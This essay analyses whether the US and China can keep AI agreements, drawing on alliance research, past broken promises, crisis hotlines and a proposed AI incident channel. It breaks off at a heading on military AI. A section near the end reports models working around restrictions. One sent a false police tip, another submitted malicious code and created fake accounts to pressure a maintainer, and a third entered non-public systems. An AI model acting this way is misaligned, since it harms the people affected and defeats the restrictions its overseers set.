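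Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch came to the opposite conclusion in 2004. In their data, democracies were less reliable allies in wartime, which they attributed to elections and shifting majorities changing what a government wants. The disagreement depends partly on how researchers count alliances and what they treat as breaking one. Allies also want the same side to win, so neither result transfers easily to rivals. A 1999 study by Leeds may be more relevant because it covered cooperation in general. It found that two democracies or two autocracies cooperated more than a mixed pair, such as the United States and China.

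Martin's argument gives little reason to trust American promises on AI so far, because Congress has approved none of them. Trump and his officials made them without Congress and can drop them the same way. In trade, the democratic checks that operated came from judges outside the negotiations, who struck down tariffs that the two presidents had already bargained over.

China's conduct since 2025 supports the claim that a centralised state can carry out its decisions. It matched American tariffs within days, and no Chinese court undid any part of the Busan truce. This does not show that the leadership will want to carry out what it agrees to. Rare-earth licences may have been slow after the Geneva deal because the ministry could not process them faster, or because the leadership wanted to keep its leverage. Shen's remark about going step by step fits the second explanation better.

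Outsiders can more easily find out why an American promise failed than why a Chinese one did, because American judges publish their reasons and cabinet members criticize each other on television. This openness doesn't make an American promise any safer, but it helps Beijing distinguish a president who cheated from one who was blocked at home. Washington has much less information for interpreting a delay in China.

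### Reaching the companies

Private companies hold most frontier models, and a deal between two presidents does not by itself bind them. This is a small problem for military restraint, because Trump and Xi can each give orders to their own armed forces. But incident reporting requires companies to tell their government what has gone wrong, and a compute limit would require them to stop doing something profitable.

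American presidents have little clear authority to forbid an AI training run. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its own orders first and demand information from industry. Biden used it in October 2023 to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Using the same law to forbid a training run would be a much bigger step.

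In the tariff ruling, three of the six justices in the majority argued that a president needs clear permission from Congress for measures of such economic importance. The other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. A compute limit on American AI laboratories would therefore probably need a new law, which the companies could lobby against and then challenge in court.

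Officials can still apply informal pressure, particularly to companies that need a licence or a government contract. Nvidia, for example, agreed to share its H20 revenue with the government although no statute set such a fee. But this pressure depends on what the company wants from the administration at the time, and a developer that wants nothing could refuse.

The Chinese government has more power to give orders, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. But it has no public rule that caps training runs either. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not require a laboratory to ask the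 regulator before training a large model.

Chinese officials often do not need a specific rule to make companies comply. They halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, and fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion in 2022. The shortage of Chinese orders for the H200 chip also suggests that companies comply when officials discourage a purchase, though some may have had commercial reasons to wait.

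This makes a Chinese promise to limit training easier to carry out, but it also makes cheating easier to organise. An official who can order a laboratory to stop a training run can also order it to resume in secret, and an employee who objected would have no independent court or newspaper to turn to. An American administration could also hide a classified project, but if it needed a private laboratory's data centres and staff, it would rely on many more people who are free to resign and talk.

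## Whether past broken promises predict future ones

Foreign officials can rarely watch a government decide whether to keep a promise, but they can see whether it kept earlier ones. If one of the two bakers opened on a Sunday last winter after promising not to, the other will probably remember it this winter. A reputation is a belief about how someone tends to behave, based on what they have done. Different people can hold different beliefs, so China can have one reputation in Washington and another in Islamabad. It can also have separate reputations for resolve (carrying out threats), honesty (telling the truth) and reliability (keeping promises). An AI agreement depends mostly on reliability, but scholars have mostly studied resolve.

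### The record against present interests

Some scholars think that leaders pay little attention to a rival's record. Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s. The German leaders believed the threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, regardless of whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* quotes Press's observation that leaders take care to keep their own commitments even though they ignore whether their adversaries keep theirs.

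Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that leaders attribute a rival's behavior to circumstances when it does what they want, and to its character when it does not. A rival that stands firm may therefore gain a reputation for toughness, but one that backs down does not gain a reputation for weakness. If leaders judge promises the same way, China and the United States will each see the other's broken promises as typical and its kept ones as forced by circumstances.

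Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that leaders infer a rival's interests from its record. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over a colony rather than fight for it. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials repeated only the conclusion that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would therefore find no direct sign that Britain's reputation had mattered.

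Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea on 2,332 militarised incidents, ranging from threats to wars, between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether the first had started a dispute with the second. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had given in to an opponent without using force. Giving in counted fully the following year, then lost a tenth of that weight each year until it no longer counted.

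A country that had given in to a challenge the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new one as a country that had not given in for ten years, after accounting for how strong the countries were and how many disputes the target usually had. Countries with no part in the original dispute were also more likely to challenge it, by about 60%. The effect persisted after a change of leader.

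In the study, a country that had given in over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Giving in over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected that the study measured who had won earlier disputes, not what anyone believed about the winners. She also pointed out that the United States carried out every threat it made from 1945 to 2007 to force a change of behaviour in a crisis, yet more of these threats have failed than succeeded since the Cold War. Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 and still refused to give way.

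There is less evidence on honesty and reliability. Anne Sartori argued in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that others are less likely to believe a government after they catch it bluffing, which gives it a reason to be honest about small matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *War on the Rocks*, cited research showing that countries that keep their alliance promises get better terms from later allies.

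In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) used United Nations records from 1945 to 2010 to study 222 cases in which one state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty while the others stayed. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the country that had left. Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, even though they also knew about the exit. Schmidt concluded that governments learn more from their own experience of a broken commitment than from someone else's. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

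A government's record helps predict whether it will keep a promise only if some governments would keep that promise and others would break it in the same position. Suppose half of all governments are reliable and keep 90% of their promises, while the other half keep 50%. An observer who knows nothing about a government gives it a 70% chance of keeping its next promise. If it breaks one, the chance that it is reliable falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance that it will keep the next promise falls to 57%. But if the next promise is so obviously in a government's interest that either kind would keep it 95% of the time, its record makes no difference.

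### China's record

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* adds that the two countries planned twice-yearly meetings to review how each responded to the other's requests for help with hacking cases.

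The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the number of networks that FireEye saw them break into fell from 60–70 a month in 2014 to fewer than 10 after autumn 2015. FireEye's own report, *Red Line Drawn* (2016), dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so compliance may not explain all of the decline. The US Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military hackers in spring 2014. John Carlin, who led the department's work on economic espionage, pointed to that case when MIT Technology Review asked about the decline.

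Some evidence suggests that the agreement itself helped. FireEye researchers, whose findings Lawfare published, saw hacking of genetic research companies fall dramatically after September 2015, although genetics was a priority in China's five-year plan. But 13 groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, and their purpose was not always clear. NDTV reported that two American companies hacked in 2016 had government contracts, so the hackers may have been trying to steal government secrets, which the agreement allowed. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that Chinese hackers might simply have become harder to detect.

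By late 2018 American officials were openly saying that China had broken the promise. That December, the Justice Department charged two men with stealing business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries, and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. The trade war had begun by then, so Beijing may have thought it had less to lose.

During the 2015 visit, Xi also told reporters, with Obama beside him, that China did not "intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a group of disputed reefs in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands. Satellite photographs soon showed anti-aircraft guns and hangars for fighter jets, and in 2018 American officials reported missiles on three of the islands. China says that these facilities are defensive and that American naval patrols militarised the area. Anyone with satellite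 pictures could see what was on the islands, but the two governments had never agreed on what would count as militarisation. Xi described an intention, which is weaker than a promise, but Obama had good reason to take it as one.

China's record under the Phase One trade deal of January 2020 is easier to judge. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over the next two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated in 2022 that China bought 57% of the promised total and none of the extra $200 billion. It came closest on farm goods, at 83% of the target. The pandemic stopped most travel and Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded for much of the period, and Bown also thought the targets had been unrealistic from the start. The Biden administration could have responded with new tariffs but did not. The US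 Trade Representative opened a formal investigation only in October 2025.

China has done better on its promise to buy soybeans than on its promise to buy other American farm goods. After the Busan meeting it promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House announced China would also buy at least $17 billion a year of other farm goods. In September, ChinaTechNews reported that Bessent considered China on target for soybeans but behind on the other goods. *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026) reports that by early November, Chinese purchases of those goods were heading for a seven-year low, with no reported sales of wheat or corn that season.

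The two governments do not agree on what the second promise was. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing never formally confirmed the $17 billion and that Washington never explained how much of it was due in 2026. China also says further purchases depend on tariff cuts the two sides agreed to in September, which were still pending in mid-November. Governments can also deliver permits more easily than sales. China renewed permits for hundreds of American beef plants, but high American prices and weak Chinese demand kept shipments low.

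### The American record

In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels and that it intended to reduce them gradually. On the same day, President Ronald Reagan signed a secret memorandum that made this conditional on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. Washington also gave Taiwan the Six Assurances. Harding notes that one of these was that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on the sales.

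In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan for about $6 billion, far above the 1982 ceiling. American sales have continued, with a package worth more than $11 billion in December 2025. Beijing considers this a broken promise. Washington answers that China's military build-up removed the condition on which the promise rested. The communiqué mentions China's policy of peaceful reunification but does not state the condition as plainly as Reagan's memorandum, so China can fairly object that it never accepted Reagan's version. In May 2026 Trump called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip", according to Harding. If he offers to limit them, he will be asking China to give something in return for restraint that it thought it had obtained in 1982.

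The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was far more precise. Iran accepted numerical limits on its uranium and centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to them. Trump had told voters that he would leave the deal, and in May 2018 he left it and reimposed sanctions. He argued that the limits expired too soon and did not cover missiles.

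According to Schmidt, Iran's president said that the US exit from the Iran nuclear deal had destroyed mutual trust, while Japan and Australia, which were not parties, reacted more mildly. If Schmidt is right that the remaining members react most strongly, Chinese officials have more reason than most to remember the exit, because China was a party. But Schmidt's statistics cover ratified treaties, so they don't show how much breaking a political agreement damages trust.

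China's complaint about the remote-access rule of November 2026 is harder to assess. In the statements that Xinhua and Global Times reported, two Chinese ministries said the rule departed from what the two sides had agreed, but neither named a specific promise. The published terms of the Busan truce required Washington to suspend the affiliates rule but did not prohibit new chip controls. Trump may have said more in private. As with the $17 billion of farm goods, only the government making the accusation has described the promise it says was broken.

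### What the kept promises had in common

| Promise | Could others count the result? | Penalty for breaking it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: no commercial hacking (2015) | Partly, from break-ins that victims detected | Sanctions and indictments | Hacking fell, then the US alleged breaches |
| China: no militarisation of the Spratlys (2015) | Yes, but the term had no agreed meaning | None stated | Missiles by 2018 |
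| China: Phase One purchases (2020) | Yes | New tariffs, which the US did not use | 57% of the total |
| China: soybeans (2025) | Yes | Loss of the truce | Near the target in November 2026 |
| China: other farm goods (2026) | Only with an agreed target for the year | Loss of the truce | Well short |
| US: limits on arms sales to Taiwan (1982) | Yes | Chinese protests and loss of cooperation | Far above the ceiling from 1992 |
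| US: relief from Iran sanctions (2015) | Yes | Iran could resume its nuclear work | The US left in 2018 |

Precise wording and countable results made it easy to see who had failed to deliver on the Phase One trade deal and the Iran nuclear deal, though they didn't keep either deal from failing. By contrast, people can still argue about whether China broke its promise on the Spratlys.

China seems more likely to keep a promise when the United States has a penalty ready. Chinese hacking fell while the United States was indicting hackers and preparing sanctions. The soybean promise is part of a truce that comes up for renewal every few months, and either side can refuse to renew it. However, China faces the same penalty over the other farm goods it promised to buy, and it has not bought the promised quantities.

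The difference may be that China wants the soybeans. It has to import them from somewhere, and 25 million tonnes is slightly less than it bought from the United States in 2024. Even an unreliable government might keep such a promise, so keeping it is weak evidence that China would keep one that went against its interests. By contrast, the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 because a new president thought the country gained too little from it, even though its terms had not changed.

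China has also kept a promise about weapons technology. In 1997 it agreed not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and American intelligence agencies later reported that it appeared to have kept the pledge. In return, the United States opened the way for American companies to sell nuclear technology to China, so Beijing had a continuing reason to comply.

These cases are too few to separate the effects of wording, penalties and benefits. They are also a biased sample, because promises that are quietly kept attract little attention. Still, neither government has a good record of keeping promises that become burdensome. They differ more in how they stop complying. Trump announced that he was leaving the Iran deal, while China never announced that it was abandoning the hacking agreement. When a government leaves openly, the other side at least knows that the agreement no longer protects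 it.

### From trade to AI

McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments and that this should count against it on AI. McGuire expects China to break an AI agreement, which nobody could verify. But the article gives no example of an arms control promise that China broke. A Chinese analyst could use the Iran deal to make the same case against the United States.

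McGuire's remedy also depends more on power than on reputation. He argues that the United States should use export controls to widen its lead, because China would be more likely to comply if it feared that the United States would use superior AI to detect and punish cheating. This is much closer to Press's view than to the view that past conduct is decisive. His argument does not explain why China should trust the United States once the lead has grown.

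*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade on China Focus, a blog at the University of California San Diego, argues that AI is different from trade. Andrade writes that tariffs and export controls failed to pull American business out of China because some 50,000 exporters could reroute their goods. By contrast, about two dozen organisations, most with close ties to the state, control frontier AI, and officials could summon their chief executives by name.

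This is a good reason to think that the governments could carry out an AI agreement if they wanted to. But Andrade's evidence is about companies evading their governments, while most of the promises in the table failed because of government decisions. China's government put missiles on the Spratly Islands, and the US government withdrew from the Iran deal. Phase One is a partial exception, since private buyers made many of the purchases. American developers may also be less obedient than the essay suggests. Andrade mentions that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude models after the company demanded guarantees about their military use.

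The statistical studies differ on whether a government's record on one subject affects its dealings on another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that giving in on one subject had little effect on territorial disputes, which suggests that a record on soybean purchases is a poor guide to behavior on AI. Schmidt, however, found that leaving an economic treaty can damage cooperation on other subjects. Bessent and He Lifeng have handled both trade and AI, so a quarrel over farm goods could easily make each less willing to believe the other about AI, even if the quarrel is poor evidence of what either government would do.

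The hacking agreement is probably a better precedent for AI than any trade deal, because both governments agreed to give up something valuable that they could do in secret, as they would under a compute limit. China seems to have complied best when the United States had penalties ready and private companies could see some of the results. FireEye could count break-ins because they happened on victims' networks, including its customers'. But a secret training run in a developer's own data centre would have no such victims to report it.

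## Reporting AI incidents and the record of crisis hotlines

Victims of an AI incident may not realise that an AI system was responsible, or know whose it was. The developer is more likely to know, and its government may know if the developer tells it. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to share some of this information through a channel for AI incidents. Each government's published account of the summit describes the channel in a single sentence.

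The US proposed the alert system through Bessent, who raised it with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September without linking it to chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At that stage it covered incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). By 10 November, Bessent was describing a direct line for prompt alerts about serious incidents involving either country's models, according to the summary of his speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

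The two descriptions cover different things, though Bessent may have been speaking loosely. A model that stole money from a Chinese bank would cause a serious incident without threatening national security. It is also unclear which models belong to which country. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026) says that Chinese models process about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. If a Texan company downloads and alters a Chinese open-weight model, then loses control of it, either government could say that the other should have reported the incident.

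The gaps that EconoTimes found in the public plans also leave the timing undefined, so "prompt" could mean an hour or a month. Huxiu, a Chinese business site with no official standing, wrote in September that Beijing had not made clear who would run its end. It said the main disagreement was over who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China did not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

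The choice of staff matters because an alert may consist of server records that a diplomat cannot interpret. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called the 2024 Geneva talks a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open. They may have set it up quietly, but there is no public sign that anyone has tested it.

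### Twelve hours after Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission at a military airfield on the island. American diplomats in Beijing spent about 12 hours trying to reach someone in authority before a senior foreign ministry official met the ambassador, Joseph Prueher. The diplomats waited almost three days to see the 24 crew members. China released the crew after 11 days, once the United States had sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

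The two presidents had shared a direct telephone line since 1998, and the two militaries had agreed that year to hold regular talks on safety at sea. Neither arrangement helped much in the first hours. The foreign ministry may not have known what had happened, since the fighter and the airfield belonged to the armed forces. Chinese officials are also reluctant to talk to foreigners in a crisis before the leadership has settled on a position. They could therefore have been unreachable even if no one had decided to punish Washington.

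In 2008 the two defence ministries set up their own telephone link. Officials normally arrange its calls in advance, so it works more like a secure conference call than a phone that a duty officer answers at any hour.

Later interruptions were clearly deliberate. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China responded by cancelling talks between military commanders, talks between defence policy officials and the meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended counter-narcotics cooperation and talks on climate change.

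On 4 February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The US government said it was for spying, while China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China received the request and turned it down, though people often describe the call as unanswered. Its defence ministry said the American response to the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

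Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California that November. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted this among the meeting's most successful outcomes from the White House's perspective. The two countries' top officers spoke by video in December, and the talks on safety at sea resumed the following April. But in July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

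### Why Beijing withholds contact

American officials tend to think a crisis line is needed most when a crisis is most likely, so they consider it reckless to suspend one in anger.

Chinese officials have compared such lines to seat belts for speeding drivers. They say the danger comes from American ships and planes operating close to China's coast. They would rather these patrols stopped, and they argue that making them safer also makes them easier to continue. Beijing also expects some respect before it will talk. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, who had replaced Wei, refused to meet Austin in Singapore while the United States still had sanctions on Li.

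Refusing contact can also work as a costly signal. Every day without contact raises the risk of an accident for both countries, so a government that accepts the risk shows some resolve. But refusing shows little resolve if Beijing thinks an accident is unlikely.

The United States has also withheld contact. It suspended high-level military exchanges after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and cut them back after the 2001 collision. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, the day before the fighter shot it down. Washington has been more inclined to cancel visits than to refuse calls in a crisis, but both governments have withheld access to their officials to show displeasure.

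China could also suspend the AI channel over an unrelated dispute, as it suspended the climate talks over Taiwan. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Beijing seemed to treat the earlier AI talks, like the climate talks, as a pillar of the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised way to manage risk.

There are some grounds for optimism. On 8 September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of training on the outputs of American models. According to Huxiu, Beijing responded but still took part in the talks that month. The comparison with speeding drivers also fits AI less well than it fits naval patrols, because either country's models could get into the other's computers. But nobody knows whether Beijing would keep an AI channel open during a crisis over Taiwan.

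### The lines to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following year, the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link. They preferred writing to speech because it gave the recipient time to translate and think. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour.

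The link proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. The Soviets could check what Johnson had said by watching what the aircraft did, which made his message more credible than a bare assurance.

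In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. This is probably the closest precedent for a US-China channel on AI incidents, and it sets a threshold for which incidents must be reported.

The incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 covered more ordinary dangers. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships, and set up yearly meetings at which naval officers reviewed the past year's incidents. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation stopped.

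The US and Soviet navies both operated all over the world, so Soviet captains gained as much from the 1972 agreement's rules as American ones did. China has less to gain from such rules because its warships seldom patrol off places like California. The agreement also dealt with events that both crews had usually seen, whereas an AI developer may be the only witness to what its model did.

### Reasons to keep quiet

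Suppose one of the two bakers finds rats in the storeroom. The rats will probably get through the wall to the rival's shop next door, so a warning would help the rival, but it would also let the rival tell every customer on the street. If the baker says nothing and the rats spread, people may never find out which shop they came from.

A government that reports an AI incident may reveal that its developers have weak security or have built a model with abilities its rival did not know about. Suppose the harm to the government from reporting, in embarrassment and lost advantage, is 2, and the harm from being caught hiding the incident is 10. The government does better to stay silent if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If the rival responds to honest reports with sanctions, raising the harm from reporting to 8, this threshold rises to 80%. Reporting may also benefit the government, for instance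 by preventing retaliation for an accident. A benefit of 1 would lower the original threshold from 20% to 10%.

An event in the spring of 2026 shows how strong the reasons for silence can be. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), citing CNN, reports that they were acting on a flawed intelligence report, written with the help of AI, that said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. In Huxiu's account of the CNN story, aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it unsound.

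The story became public on 18 September because four anonymous sources had talked to CNN. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman claimed not to know about it. Bessent proposed the alert system two days later, and Huxiu suggests that the near miss was the reason. Neither government has said so, and Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk about AI. Even if the system had existed in the spring, it might not have helped. To use it, the Pentagon would have had to admit that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake, when it had good reason to expect that Beijing would never find out.

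Silence is also weak evidence of concealment. Suppose a country has a 20% chance each quarter of an incident serious enough to report. Suppose also that an honest government reports every incident, a secretive one reports none, and a rival initially considers the two equally likely. After one quarter without a report, the rival should put the chance that the government is honest at 44%. After a year without one, that chance is still 29%.

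A government could also abuse the channel by sending false reports. It might invent an emergency to see how its rival reacts, or to make the rival disconnect important systems. A more tempting lie would be to pass off spying as an accident. If Chinese officials caught American hackers in a government network, Washington could say that a model had escaped from a test. This excuse is more plausible than it used to be, because American companies have disclosed cases of models getting into other people's systems.

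### What would make a report believable

The 20% figure above depends on the reporting threshold, and a low threshold makes silence much more suspicious. If the two governments also had to report minor incidents, and an honest government had an 80% chance of having at least one to report each quarter, a single silent quarter would cut the chance that a government was honest from 50% to 17%.

The British research group CLTR counted 306 cases of AI systems out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day, according to Huxiu. If governments sent an alert for every case, officials would soon stop reading the alerts. The governments could instead reserve the alert line for emergencies and exchange a list of smaller incidents every month, much as the American and Soviet navies did each year. Each government could check the other's list against what companies had published and what its own network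 operators had seen.

The threshold for urgent alerts should depend on facts that both sides can establish. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. The United States and China both belong to a convention, signed that September, that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that may spread significant radiation to another country. An AI equivalent might cover any model that entered a computer system in the other country without permission. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for a way to discuss fast-moving incidents that cross borders, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

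Shared technical evidence would make individual reports easier to believe. Suppose an American model gets into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. The report could list the internet addresses the model used, the times it was active and the files it opened, and the hospital's engineers could compare these with their own records. A spy agency using the accident as a cover story would have to disclose everything it had accessed, which most bluffers would be unwilling to do. Matching records would still only show what happened in the network. To show that nobody had ordered the intrusion, the developer would also need to hand over the model's instructions, which might reveal how the company tests or trains its systems.

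Kyle Chan of Brookings, who spoke at the same event as Sheehan, suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, and expanding from there. This approach is more politically acceptable than a detailed treaty. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Officials who share this view may see a fixed list of reportable incidents as the start of regulation.

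Routine tests are much less controversial. If Chinese and American operators exchanged a message every day, each side would quickly learn if the line had broken or the other had stopped answering. China could still close the channel in a crisis, but American officials would not spend 12 hours wondering whether anyone had received their message. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared understanding of how to respond to an alert, and that one might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Exercises with invented incidents would give them some practice in responding.

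### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

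The channel would almost certainly not have covered this incident, because the tip affected one American police department, did no lasting harm and had no connection to China. Other incidents from 2026 come closer to what the channel would cover.

| Incident in 2026 | Who could have reported it first | When it became public | Would a national security threshold cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US forces nearly board a Chinese ship (spring) | The US military | September | Yes, if near misses count |
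| An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service (June) | OpenAI | By mid-November | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos 5 submits malicious code to a real software project (July) | The UK AI Security Institute | October | Only if the code had spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to the police (July) | Anthropic | October | No |

The malicious code came from a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which described it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. But people in any country can install open-source software, and if the code had reached Chinese users, it would have been unclear who should warn Beijing, because a British institute was testing an American model and Britain has no part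 in the channel.

The Philadelphia case still helps show who would have known what, and when. In July the police had the tip but no reason to think an AI had sent it. Anthropic could have found out from its own records, but took about two months to notice and tell the police. The US government could hardly have warned anyone before then. Even a one-hour deadline would not have helped if it ran from the moment of discovery.

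Domestic reporting rules would only partly help. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The Chinese government may therefore learn of an incident sooner than the US government, but both countries' rules depend on someone noticing the incident first.

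If Claude had sent the tip to a Chinese police website, and the Chinese police had traced it in August to an American company, Beijing could have used the channel to ask about it. American officials could truthfully have replied that they knew of no such incident, but Beijing could not have told this answer from a lie. To give a better answer, the official at the American end would have needed to get Anthropic to search its records that day.

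## Human control of military AI

To keep a promise about its own weapons, a government only has to give its armed forces the right orders and make sure they obey, whereas to report an AI incident it may first need a company to search its records. The United States and China have reportedly made two promises about their own weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should be involved in major military actions.

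### What each government said

The Lima statement appears in both governments' accounts of the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed" the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed" but is otherwise the same. Han and Yang's Chinese-language report for Xinhua gives the same principle. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, calls this a signed agreement, but neither government mentions a signature.

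The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese accounts leave this out. Xi may have said something vaguer than the Americans reported, or his officials may not have wanted to publicise a remark about non-nuclear weapons.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ much more. In his television interview, as quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described the understanding in three ways: first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the order to start a campaign. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, so it would be unfair to read too much into his wording, but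 neither government has published a text that would settle which version is right.

Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report presented this as Xi's own view and did not mention weapons. The only agreement it listed was the action plan for the wider relationship. A longer Chinese-language version uses the American term "super intelligence" in its account of Trump's remarks, but in that account Trump asks for more cooperation in the field and does not accept a limit. Xi had made a similar point at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi edition, so his words in Shenzhen do not signal a new agreement.

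No official Chinese text seems to have confirmed the military understanding by early December. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. Taken literally, Xi's general phrase covers military AI, and Beijing does not appear to have contradicted Bessent. But if China later fields weapons that break the rule Bessent described, it can say it never agreed to that rule.

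### Deciding, approving and interrupting

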